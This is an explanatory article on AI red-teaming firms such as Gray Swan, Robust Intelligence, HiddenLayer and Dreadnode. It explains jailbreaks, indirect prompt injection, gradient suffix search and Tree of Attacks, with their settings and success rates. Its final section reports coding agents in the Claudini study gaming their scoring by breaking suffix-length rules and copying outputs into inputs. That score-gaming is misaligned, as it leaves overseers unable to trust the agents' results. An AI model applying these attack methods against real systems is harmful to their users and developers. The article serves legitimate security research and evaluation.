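# AI red-teaming and AI security companies founded by adversarial machine learning researchers

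## Adversarial machine learning and the researchers who founded companies

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs or training data built to make a machine learning system fail, and of defences against them. It developed in universities, mostly as research on image recognition. Since 2019, several companies have turned it into a business. They attack customers' AI systems to find weak points or sell software that blocks attacks while the systems are in use, and most now do both. Robust Intelligence, Lakera, HiddenLayer, Haize Labs and Gray Swan are among the best known. Their customers include banks, government agencies and frontier labs (companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models).

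A lab that hires one of these companies pays for attacks on its own product, which may suit both sides. Governments, other businesses and the public also want to know how easily a model fails, though its developer would sometimes rather they did not find out. Independent attack capacity is the skill, access, money and freedom to attack a chosen AI system and publish the result without its developer's consent. University researchers have had some of this capacity for as long as the field has existed. It is less clear whether a company can keep it once its customers, investors or owners include the developers of the systems it would attack.

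### The basic kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system err. The usual illustration is a photograph with added noise, too faint to see, that makes an image classifier name the wrong object. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who test defences, cites two 2013 papers for the idea, one by Christian Szegedy and colleagues and the other by Battista Biggio and colleagues.

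*Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues, 2018) studied LendingClub, an online lending platform that graded loan applicants from A to G. An A brought an interest rate of 5 to 8 per cent and a G one of 25 to 29 per cent. A single step between grades could change the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points, so applicants had a reason to misstate their figures slightly. The four researchers, all at Harvard, had no access to LendingClub's own model. They used 421,095 applications from 2015 to build a small neural network that predicted the grade from 50 facts about the applicant, such as credit score and the ratio of debt to income. It graded 94.46 per cent of its test cases correctly. Changing the numbers by an average of 1.3 per cent each made the network misgrade 95 per cent of the applications.

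Most of their attacks used knowledge of the network's inner workings to calculate the small changes that would mislead it most. One attack didn't need that knowledge. It changed a single entry, the ratio of the loan to the applicant's income, which a real applicant could also do by rounding. The researchers still found it quite effective.

They also tried a defence, training the network on five kinds of altered application as well as on honest ones. An algorithm kept shifting the training towards whichever kind was causing the most errors. The aim was to find the model $h$ that minimises $\max_i L_i(h)$, the error against the worst attack, where $L_i(h)$ is the model's error against attack $i$. Accuracy in the worst case rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which is a real gain, but the model still got three answers in ten wrong against attacks that the defenders knew in advance.

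Language models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a homework helper trained not to write whole essays might decline when a pupil asks for an essay on volcanoes. The pupil might then ask for a story in which a girl reads her essay on volcanoes to her class, and the helper might write the story with the whole essay in it.

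Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content that the model reads during a task. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to summarise a hotel's reviews, and one reviewer has added a line instructing any AI that reads the page to finish with a recipe for pancakes. The traveller gets the summary and the recipe. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim. The user may never notice the attack if its effect is less obvious than an added recipe.

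Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent or in public tests, to find its failures before others do. A furniture shop might pay a contractor to spend a week trying to get its sales chatbot to promise free delivery that the shop doesn't offer, and then fix whatever worked. The contractor can use jailbreaks, prompt injections or persistence. Except in public tests, the owner agrees to the attacks beforehand and can set limits on them.

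### From image classifiers to language models

Image classifiers gave researchers a well-defined version of the problem. The attacker may change the pixels by no more than a fixed small amount, and the attack succeeds if the label changes. Even so, teams repeatedly announced robust models that others soon broke by trying harder. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* cites seventeen papers, from 2016 to 2019, showing that proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. Nicholas Carlini wrote or co-wrote at least six of them.

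How secure a loan model appears can depend heavily on the rules of the test. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial-risk models, includes a set of LendingClub records. It first let an attack alter the applications freely, then discarded every result that broke the constraints on a valid application, which left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. When the attack had to keep values valid at every step and could change only the entries that an applicant can change, the average rose to 2,832.3. The models had looked almost safe in the first test because the attack had not searched among valid applications. On a set of payment records called IEEE-CIS, however, limiting what the attacker could change suppressed the attacks. Training on attacked inputs, much as Sarkar and colleagues had done, was the strongest defence in the benchmark, while a simple check for statistically unusual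 inputs was unreliable.

Research has since moved to large language models, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field now studies problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, while even the old pixel problem remains largely unsolved. Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, so the input has no natural limit. The output is free text, so somebody has to decide whether a vague or half-wrong answer counts as a failure. The paper offers more argument than measurement, but few people have broken more defences than Carlini, one of its four authors.

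Models keep failing, so a company that sells attacks has plenty to find. But a customer who learns that a model resisted, say, 98 per cent of attacks doesn't know much without also knowing which attacks were used, how many attempts each one got and who judged the answers. A customer who can't check those details has to trust the company.

People with this expertise now work at universities, at frontier labs and at companies they founded. Universities still produce much of the open research; Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote that paper, runs a group at ETH Zurich. Frontier labs have hired others, including Carlini, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. The three groups overlap a good deal. Zico Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, a founder of Gray Swan and a member of OpenAI's board, and Yaron Singer was for a time both a Harvard professor and the chief executive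 of Robust Intelligence.

Academics can attack any system they have access to and publish the results, usually on a small budget. Lab employees can work on models that nobody outside the lab has seen, but their employer decides what they can share. Founders have to find customers, and what those customers want varies by firm.

### Four questions about independence

The independence of an attack on an AI system depends on who chooses the target, who grants access to it, who may publish the result and who pays.

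The Harvard loan study does well on most of these criteria. The researchers chose LendingClub themselves, used data the platform had put online, and presented the result at an academic workshop. Nothing in the paper suggests that LendingClub paid for the study or had a say in it. Its weakness is limited access. The study attacked a stand-in, which can't show exactly how the real system would have fared.

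In commercial work, the contract normally names the target. A company hired to test a bank's chatbot learns only as much about the underlying language model as the chatbot exposes. A company that picks its own targets needs another reason to spend the time, such as publicity or a research grant.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its parameters, and attack it without permission. Anyone with an account can also attack a commercial chatbot, though the developer can watch the attempts and close the account. Only the developer can provide a model before its release, or a version without its usual safeguards, so the most useful tests of a new model tend to need the developer's consent.

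Coordinated disclosure is an old compromise in computer security. Whoever finds a flaw tells the affected company first, allows time for a repair and then publishes. A contract can instead give the customer a veto over publication, and many red-team reports never reach anyone but the client.

A red-teaming firm's sources of income affect its work even where no contract mentions this. A firm that earns much of its income from one lab has a reason to attack another lab's model first, or to word its findings gently. Income from businesses that only use AI models is less of a problem, since a bank, for example, has good reason to want to know the faults of what it buys. But the bank cares about its own chatbot and may have no interest in failures that would trouble a government.

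### Where the founders came from

Adversarial machine learning researchers founded only some of these companies. The table lists the closest matches first.

| Firm | Founders | Year | Earlier work | Early or best-known product | Does the label fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter, Andy Zou | by 2024 | Attack and defence research at Carnegie Mellon | Automated attack tests; the Arena | Yes |
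| Robust Intelligence | Yaron Singer, Kojin Oshiba | 2019 | Algorithms and robust learning at Harvard | AI Firewall | Yes |
| Haize Labs | Leonard Tang, Richard Liu, Steve Li | 2023 | Study at Harvard, with research on robustness by Tang | Haizing Suite | Partly |
| Dreadnode | Will Pearce, Nick Landers | by 2024 | Hired attacks on company networks; corporate AI red teams | Crucible | Yes, as practitioners |
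| HiddenLayer | Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns, James Ballard | 2022 | Threat research and data science at security companies | MLDR, a model monitor | No |
| Lakera | David Haber, Matthias Kraft, Mateo Rojas-Carulla | 2021 | Applied AI in aviation, finance and large technology companies | Gandalf; a prompt firewall | No |
| Protect AI | Ian Swanson, Badar Ahmed, Daryan Dehghanpisheh | 2021 or 2022 | AI business at Amazon and Oracle | NB Defense | No |

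#### University research

Gray Swan is the clearest case. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, co-wrote *The limitations of deep learning in adversarial settings* in 2016 with Nicolas Papernot and others. Two years later, Sarkar and colleagues, among them the future founders of Robust Intelligence, used the attack from that paper on their loan model. In 2023 Fredrikson, Kolter and Andy Zou, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, published an automated method for writing jailbreaks with several others. They developed it on open-weight models and found that the jailbreaks also worked on commercial chatbots. They chose the targets themselves and did not need permission from any lab.

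Gray Swan describes its founders as the team that pioneered the search for vulnerabilities in large language models, a claim that is well supported. Its leadership page now lists Fredrikson and Kolter as co-founders, but not Zou. The company sells automated attack tests, continuous red teaming and protection for models in use. It also runs the Arena, a network that it says has more than 23,000 red teamers. It names frontier labs among its customers, and the researchers who broke the labs' chatbots as outsiders in 2023 now do much of their work with the labs' cooperation.

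Robust Intelligence also came out of research, though Singer was better known for work on algorithms and optimisation than on attacks. In *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, Warner traces the idea to a start-up that Singer ran as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its algorithms kept giving wrong answers because they treated a model's predictions as facts. Later, at Harvard, an undergraduate named Kojin Oshiba got special permission to attend Singer's graduate seminar, and the two began to write papers together, including the loan study. The algorithm behind the study's defence came from a 2017 paper by Singer, Robert Chen and others.

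Sources disagree about when Robust Intelligence was founded. The company's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* gives 2019, as does Sequoia Capital, its first investor. CTech's *Cisco to acquire Yaron Singer’s Robust Intelligence to enhance AI security* gives 2021, which can't be right if, as Warner reports, Singer was pitching to JPMorgan Chase in late 2019 and made a first sale in September 2020. Seedtable's *Yaron Singer*, an entry in a start-up directory, adds Alexander Rilee and Eric Balkanski as co-founders, but the company's page lists only Singer and Oshiba.

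The first product was the AI Firewall, which the company described as software that learns a particular model's weaknesses and wraps around it to keep it from making mistakes. It was an early runtime filter, which is software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions during use and blocks some of them. The travel company Expedia was the first buyer, and it agreed to the purchase when the product was only a mock-up in a design program. Oshiba remembers thinking that the team now had to make it work. Seven of the twelve employees left three months before the delivery date, and the remaining five finished the job. Warner wrote this account for Sequoia, which had a strong reason to flatter the firm, so the embarrassing parts are probably the most reliable.

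In January 2023, a consulting company was close to signing a seven-figure contract with Robust Intelligence. Then the consulting company's chief executive came back from Davos, where everyone had been talking about large language models, and doubted that Robust Intelligence's products were still relevant. Other customers also stopped spending on older kinds of AI. Singer asked Oshiba and two engineers to build a working filter for language models in six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on the project.

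In 2024 the firm advised on The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and Singer told Warner that the team had found a way for anyone to extract complete articles from models like ChatGPT. Cisco, an established network and security company, bought the firm that same year.

Haize Labs also came from Harvard, but was founded by students. eMerge Americas' *Leonard Tang*, a first-person speaker biography, lists adversarial robustness first, ahead of mathematical reasoning, computational neuroscience and interpretability. Tang gave up a doctoral place at Stanford before starting. AI Engineer's *Leonard Tang* dates the company to 2023 and describes its first concern as jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other weaknesses. Tang is the reason to count Haize Labs as founded by an adversarial machine learning researcher, since the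 usual accounts describe Richard Liu and Steve Li only as Harvard graduates and co-founders.

The year Haize Labs started is also slightly uncertain. Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a company profile on a job site, cites a press report in which Tang later dated the start to 2024, and another from September 2024 that describes the company as seven months old. The three founders may have formed it in 2023 and begun in earnest a few months later. Its early products were the Haizing Suite, which automated red teaming, and Sphynx, which looked for hallucinations.

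#### The security industry

Will Pearce and Nick Landers, the founders of Dreadnode, learned adversarial machine learning while working together at a consultancy that broke into clients' networks to test them. They noticed that some of those networks contained machine learning systems. In 2019 they attacked the e-mail filter of Proofpoint, a security vendor, which wrote its scores into the headers of messages. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, explains that an outsider could collect those scores, build a copy of the model and use it to learn which messages would score well. The Harvard authors had used a similar method when they trained a stand-in for LendingClub's model, but they never tried their altered applications on LendingClub, whereas Pearce and Landers wanted to get past the real filter. In Decibel's *Dreadnode*, an interview with one of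 the company's investors, they concede that the work "lacked any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked".

So the label fits Dreadnode if research includes work published as a catalogue entry and a conference talk. Pearce went on to lead AI red teams at Microsoft and NVIDIA, and Landers became head of research at the security-testing firm NetSPI, according to SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*. Their first platform, Crucible, lets security workers practise attacking AI models. By November 2026, Brad Palm was chief executive and the security vendor CrowdStrike had agreed to buy the company, according to Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (2026).

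HiddenLayer's founders, Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard, encountered adversarial machine learning when their employer's product was attacked. They worked at Cylance, an antivirus company that used machine learning to recognise malicious software. In a letter to the US standards agency NIST, HiddenLayer (2024) describes a "serious, real-world adversarial machine learning attack" in 2019 that let attackers evade detection wherever Cylance's product was running. The three had to respond to it, and none of Cylance's conventional security controls had helped.

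Dark Reading's *Startup aims to secure AI machine learning development* attributes the attack that led to HiddenLayer's founding to researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm, who fooled the model by adding harmless content to malicious files. This was independent research on a commercial product, although HiddenLayer's letter, which links to Skylight's published write-up, gives the impression of a crime.

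HiddenLayer's founders have backgrounds in security engineering. According to the company, Sestito did threat research at Cylance, Qualys and Agari. Burns built models that classify cyber threats and had published some work as an undergraduate. Ballard has a business degree and worked on data science teams at Agari and Qualys. DEVOPSdigest's *HiddenLayer Emerges from Stealth* (2022) dates the launch to July of that year, with a product called Machine Learning Detection and Response (MLDR). MLDR monitors the inputs and outputs of a customer's model, and can raise an alarm, isolate the attacker or feed the attacker misleading answers. The company says MLDR needs no access to the customer's raw data or algorithms.

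HiddenLayer has since built up the research capability its founders lacked. By early 2024 its team had reported finding thousands of models in public repositories that contained poisoned data, hidden backdoors or malicious code. The team needed no permission for that search because anyone could download the models. In September 2026 HiddenLayer counted 39 granted patents on attack detection, model protection and related subjects.

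#### Applied AI and the cloud

Lakera's founders are harder to classify because sources describe their backgrounds differently. Lakera says it was founded in 2021 by "ex-Google and Meta ML engineers". Check Point, the security vendor that later agreed to buy Lakera, also mentions experience in the aerospace industry. *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts*, by Lakera's investor Citi Ventures, is more specific. It attributes the Google and Facebook experience to one founder, Mateo Rojas-Carulla, who had also worked at Credit Suisse. It says David Haber and Matthias Kraft came from Daedalean, a company that develops autonomous flight, where Haber was head of AI and Kraft led visual positioning. Citi Ventures' articles differ on Haber's experience, with one giving him nine years in AI altogether and *Securing Gen AI* placing all nine at Daedalean.

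These accounts contain no mention of earlier research on attacks. Kraft's doctorate is in theoretical physics. Haber and Kraft had experience with systems in which a model's error can bring down an aircraft, which is respectable preparation for work on robustness, though different from Fredrikson's. Lakera became known for Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and for a filter that Citi Ventures calls a prompt firewall.

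Of these companies, Protect AI least fits the description of a company founded by adversarial machine learning researchers, although it worked on AI security from the start. Before Protect AI, Ian Swanson had sold two software companies, one to American Express and one to Oracle, and then run a worldwide AI business at Amazon Web Services, where he saw thousands of customers putting models into use and hardly anyone securing them. GeekWire dates the company's launch to 2021, while SiliconANGLE's *AI and machine learning cybersecurity startup Protect AI raises $35M* (2023) gives its founding year as 2022. Its investor boldstart first invested in March 2022, which is consistent with either date. Its first product, NB Defense, was a free tool released in December 2022 that looked for security flaws in Jupyter notebooks, the interactive documents in which data scientists write much of their code.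 It therefore dealt more with the software around a model than with the model itself.

Before that, the company had focused on adversarial machine learning and found little demand, GeekWire reports. Robust Intelligence had a similar experience. In 2019 an engineer at JPMorgan Chase told Singer that there was no need for such a product yet. Expedia's head of data science bought the AI Firewall at least as much to catch ordinary mistakes in Expedia's own models as to stop attackers. After ChatGPT appeared, Swanson said, "the conversation at every boardroom flipped overnight".

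## How automated attack tools search for failures

Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot by hand types a request, reads the reply and tries a better idea. Most attack tools these companies sell automate that routine. A proposer writes an attack, the target (the system under test) answers, a judge scores the answer, and the score guides the next attempt. The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

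The homework helper, for example, isn't supposed to write whole essays. The proposer sends a request for an essay on volcanoes, the helper refuses, and the judge scores the reply 1 out of 10. A request for an outline gets half a page of notes, which scores 4. The proposer builds on that with a request for the notes in full sentences, and the reply scores 8. The proposer kept whatever raised the score, so it didn't need to be told to start with an outline.

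Attack prompts can come from a fixed list of known attacks, an optimisation algorithm or another language model. Unlike a fixed list, a language model can adapt when the target refuses. But it may itself refuse to write attacks, so testers often use a model whose safety training has been removed. It can also drift off topic and end up with a harmless question that the target readily answers.

The target may differ from the system that people use. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models through their programming interface, without the filters and monitoring that a finished product might add. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, returned an empty reply in 44 per cent of the attempts in the main comparison. An empty reply counts as a failed attack, but it reveals little about what the model does when it answers.

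The scores also can't guide the proposer if every failed attempt gets the same lowest score, which leaves it guessing at what to try next. And a proposer that keeps high-scoring attempts will exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target's.

### Suffix search

Gray Swan's founders used an early version of this loop to produce the automated jailbreaks they published in 2023. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the harmful request unchanged and added a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Their proposer was an algorithm that needed full access to the target's parameters.

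The search aims at the first few words of the reply, because a model that begins by agreeing to help usually goes on to do so. For a request $q$, a suffix $s$ and an agreeable opening $t$, the algorithm looks for the suffix that minimises

$$L(s) = -\log p(t \mid q, s),$$

which makes the model as likely as possible to open its reply with $t$. No judge reads any answers during the search, since the probability of $t$ serves as the score.

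Trying every possible token at all 20 positions would have taken too long, so the researchers used the model's parameters to calculate a gradient, which let them quickly estimate how much each swap would lower $L$. At every step, they shortlisted the 256 most promising tokens for each position, drew 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, ran the model on all of them and kept the one with the lowest $L$. Over 500 steps, the search ran the model 256,000 times.

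A single suffix, optimised on 25 harmful requests, succeeded on 98 per cent of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84 per cent of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open-weight models. The researchers then tried suffixes optimised on open-weight models against commercial chatbots, and counted a request as a success if any suffix worked on it. By that measure, they succeeded on 86.6 per cent of 388 requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9 per cent of those to GPT-4, but only 2.1 per cent of those to Claude 2. The best single suffix worked on 34.5 per cent of requests to GPT-4, compared with 8 per cent for requests without a suffix.

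Zou and colleagues suspected that the attacks carried over so well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. The suffixes got better at breaking commercial models in about the first half of one 500-step run, then got worse, apparently because they had become too specialised. The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

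Suffixes found on one model soon became much less effective against commercial ones. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) tried 50 suffixes that had worked on Vicuna. None worked on GPT-4 and four worked on GPT-3.5, perhaps because OpenAI had updated its models against them. Most such suffixes are also gibberish, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is can catch them. The search method has outlasted the suffixes it produced. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the company released a free, lightweight version of the method called nanoGCG in July 2024.

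### Tree of Attacks

Most of the *Tree of Attacks* team, including Singer, worked at Robust Intelligence. They wanted an attack that required no more access than a customer has and used prompts that read like ordinary language. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, used the open-weight model Vicuna-13B as the proposer and GPT-4 as the judge.

In each round, the proposer writes four variations on each remaining prompt. The judge first discards any that no longer make the original request. The target answers the rest, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go to the next round with a record of the target's replies. The search runs for up to ten rounds.

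With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, the full method succeeded on 84 per cent of requests and used 22.5 queries on average. When the proposer wrote only one variation at a time, the success rate fell to 48 per cent, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times to make up for having fewer prompts. Without the check for straying, the success rate was 72 per cent and the number of queries more than doubled compared with the full method.

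The table gives both teams' published results. The teams used different requests, judges and versions of some models, so small differences between their results mean little. The suffix figure for Llama-2 comes from a direct attack using its parameters, and the other suffix figures come from suffixes made on other models.

| Target | Suffix search: success | Tree of Attacks: success | Tree of Attacks: mean queries |
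|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.6% | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 46.9% | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 94% | 16.2 |
| PaLM-2 | 66.0% | 98% | 16.2 |
| Claude 2 | 2.1% | not tested | |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 60% | 116.2 |

Tree of Attacks did better on most of the commercial models and needed very few queries, but it almost never broke Llama-2, which the suffix search broke easily. A company that can test a model only by sending it prompts may therefore miss failures that someone with access to its parameters would find.

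Mehrotra and colleagues also put Meta's Llama Guard filter between GPT-4 and the attacker. Tree of Attacks still succeeded on 84 per cent of requests. Robust Intelligence sold its own filter, so it stood to gain from that result, but it had published the method and anyone could repeat the test.

Tree of Attacks is now a standard part of attack toolkits, but newer models resist it far better. Franco ran it in 2026 with 7,826 harmful requests. It succeeded on 8.5 per cent of them against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and 8.8 per cent against Claude Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Better models don't account for the whole drop, because Franco used stricter judging and smaller trees than the originals, with three rounds and four surviving prompts. But about half of the successes came in the first round, which suggests that larger trees would have added only modestly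 to the total.

Much of Fable 5's advantage came from its empty replies. Among attempts that got an answer, attacks succeeded 10.1 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7 per cent against Fable 5 and 12.1 per cent against Fable 5.1. The models differed far more when the proposer reworded a request persuasively just once, with no feedback from the target. This worked on 7.6 per cent of requests to Fable 5.1, against 0.4 per cent for Fable 5. Franco used a newer proposer against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the gap.

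Franco's tests used the models' standard interface and cost money. Franco also planned a campaign against Fable 5.1 using a related method, in which a proposer keeps refining one prompt at a time, but abandoned it because of the cost after the credit ran out.

### Attack success rate and its errors

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. If 30 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 3 per cent. Some testers instead measure the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeded, which can give a much higher rate.

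Suppose that each attack has a 1 per cent chance of success and that attempts are independent of one another. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A developer could truthfully describe this model as 99 per cent resistant even though a patient attacker will probably succeed.

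Repeated attacks on a model are not independent of one another. In a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some test scenarios and almost never in others. A buyer therefore can't calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, and needs results from a test that allows 100.

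The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, without added safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. Another VentureBeat article places the Opus 4.5 results in coding environments, while The Decoder attributes them to the benchmark. A success rate is of little use if the setting is not clearly identified.

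Judges also make mistakes, and early ones were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the suffix-search team in counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal". This test would count complete nonsense as a success but miss replies that apologise and then supply the forbidden material, which are common. About a fifth of the jailbreaks that Franco confirmed opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing.

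Most tools now use language models as judges. These read the whole reply, but even a fairly accurate judge can overstate the success rate when real successes are rare. If 1 per cent of 10,000 attacks work, a judge that catches 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures will report 90 real successes and 198 false ones. The reported success rate is then 2.9 per cent, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false.

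The same judge would work well on a weak model. If half of all attacks worked, it would report a success rate of 46 per cent, and only about 2 per cent of the reported breaks would be false. So a judge that was good enough for the models of 2023 may be poor for models that rarely fail.

Repeated attempts make a false report more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable responses as failures, and its errors are independent, a model that never fails still has an 87 per cent chance of at least one reported failure in 100 attempts. A tool that stops at the first reported failure would then end its search without having found a real one.

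Franco's study suggests how large these errors can be. A quick judge scored the answers during the attacks. Five models from five companies then rechecked every attack it had flagged, and Franco counted only those that at least four of them confirmed. The share confirmed ranged from 15.5 per cent of flagged attacks in one campaign to 93.8 per cent in another.

The five judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5 per cent of the flagged attacks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20 per cent. Opus 4.8 would have looked slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 if Franco had required one vote, but Fable 5.1 was clearly weaker with four votes required. The panel reviewed only the attacks that the quick judge had flagged, so any real jailbreaks that the quick judge missed remain uncounted.

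### What the companies disclose about their tools

Gray Swan's automated tool, Shade, tests the customer's exact combination of model, prompts, data and tools, according to the company's *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*. Its attack patterns come partly from more than 1.8 million attempts by people in the company's competitions. The company's *Close the AI Attack Surface* adds that Shade adapts and combines techniques during a test, and that its findings feed the company's runtime filter.

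According to the product's documentation, *AI Vulnerability Assessment*, customers receive detailed reports with test cases they can reproduce, which lets them check individual findings. The documentation doesn't explain how Shade writes its attacks, how many attempts a test includes or how the judge reaches its decisions.

Anthropic's system cards, which report the tests made on its models, have provided more detail. VentureBeat describes campaigns of 200 attempts in which the attacker uses reinforcement learning to learn from what has worked. In an article on Claude Opus 4.8, it reports that 7.03 per cent of Shade's single attempts against the model succeeded in a coding environment, and that Anthropic's safeguards cut this to 2.09 per cent. Judging errors have also affected Gray Swan. *Gray Swan*, an online summary of its work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company and Anthropic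 found and corrected grading problems in a benchmark that Gray Swan helps to maintain.

Haize Labs' *How does automated red teaming work?* says the company develops its own algorithms to search a model's possible inputs for those that cause a particular behaviour, but gives no success rates or query counts. The approach draws on Tang's undergraduate thesis at Harvard, *Automated and Flexible Stress-Testing for the Robustification of Large Language Model Systems* (2024).

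By 2025 Haize Labs' interest had moved beyond jailbreaks. In the talk *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era* (2025), Tang compared the method to fuzz testing, an old practice in which programmers feed software large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Crashes are easy to recognise in ordinary software, but Haize Labs was testing products such as a bank's voice agents, and deciding whether an agent handled a caller properly takes judgment. Much of the talk therefore dealt with judges. Tang presented Verdict, a system for building a judge out of several model calls, and j1-micro, a model trained to assess answers.

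The fullest account is Dreadnode's *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), which describes an AI agent that takes a goal in plain English, chooses the attacks, writes a script to run them and reports the results. The agent draws on more than 45 attack strategies, 130 scorers and 450 transforms, which rewrite a prompt, for instance by translating it or putting it into code. Otto, reporting on CrowdStrike's plan to buy Dreadnode, puts the number of known attack methods at more than 100. Either the library has grown since the paper appeared in May 2026 or the two counts are based on different definitions.

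Dreadnode's attacks on older systems such as image classifiers follow the same four steps. The agent's scripts use an open-source toolkit, so a user can read, change and rerun them. Operators can also overrule the automated judgments.

As a demonstration, Dheekonda and colleagues attacked Meta's Llama Scout, an open-weight model, without writing any code by hand, and reported a success rate of about 85 per cent. They mainly used Tree of Attacks together with transforms. A high score against one fairly weak model is weak evidence of how the tool would do against the strongest ones.

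A large library of transforms isn't necessarily effective. Many transforms disguise a prompt in a fixed way, and Franco found that ciphers, standard role-play templates and similar tricks almost never worked on Anthropic's models. Of 46,956 such attempts on each model, 0.17 per cent succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent against Fable 5. Dreadnode can combine its transforms with an adaptive search, which may work better. The old attacks are still worth running, because a customer may be using a weaker model or may have reintroduced an old vulnerability while changing its system.

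Established security vendors describe much the same design. Palo Alto Networks' *An Automated Approach to Red Teaming Language Models and AI Applications* recommends combining a library of known attacks with adaptive agents that learn from scores. Because the loop is publicly known, a specialist company has to offer something more, such as better starting attacks or a more reliable judge.

### Agents that invent attack methods

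In all of these tools, people designed the search that the machine carried out. *Claudini* (2026) automated part of the design. For this project, researchers at several institutions, including Imperial College London and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, gave a coding agent the code and results of 33 published attack algorithms, many of them descendants of the 2023 suffix search. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments. It read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the score to decide what to try next. A typical run included about 100 such experiments.

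One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe for other systems. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its best algorithm got past the model 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent for the best existing algorithm.

Another experiment tested whether the agent could find more general methods. The agent developed algorithms for making three small models produce random strings of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained to resist it. The best one succeeded in all 50 test cases. The strongest earlier method had a success rate of 82 per cent, even after an automated search for its best settings.

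The agent mostly combined parts of existing methods and adjusted their settings. The algorithm that broke Meta-SecAlign every time built on a 2024 method co-written by Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive. An early attempt in the same run borrowed from a faster suffix search by Haize Labs. When the researchers took away the library and left the agent with only the original suffix search and the internet, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12 (lower is better).

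The agent also exploited the scoring. In one run, after about 95 versions, it stopped finding legitimate improvements and began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, trying many random starting points and reusing earlier answers. These tricks greatly improved its scores on the request it was practising on, but didn't help with new ones. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the required output into the input. The researchers caught these shortcuts because they read the agents' work and kept some test cases hidden. Buyers of automated tests should want their suppliers to do both.

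*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should have to survive this kind of automated attack before it is considered robust. That would weaken one reason for hiring scarce specialists, because combining and tuning known attacks now takes mostly computing time. Automation may also be more effective than manual effort in ordinary attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. However, the people who automated their attacks may have been more skilled to begin with, and Dreadnode has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells automation.

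*Claudini*'s attacks require the target model's parameters, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run them directly on those companies' closed models. Independent researchers can already use them to test open-weight models, and the team has released its attacks and code publicly.

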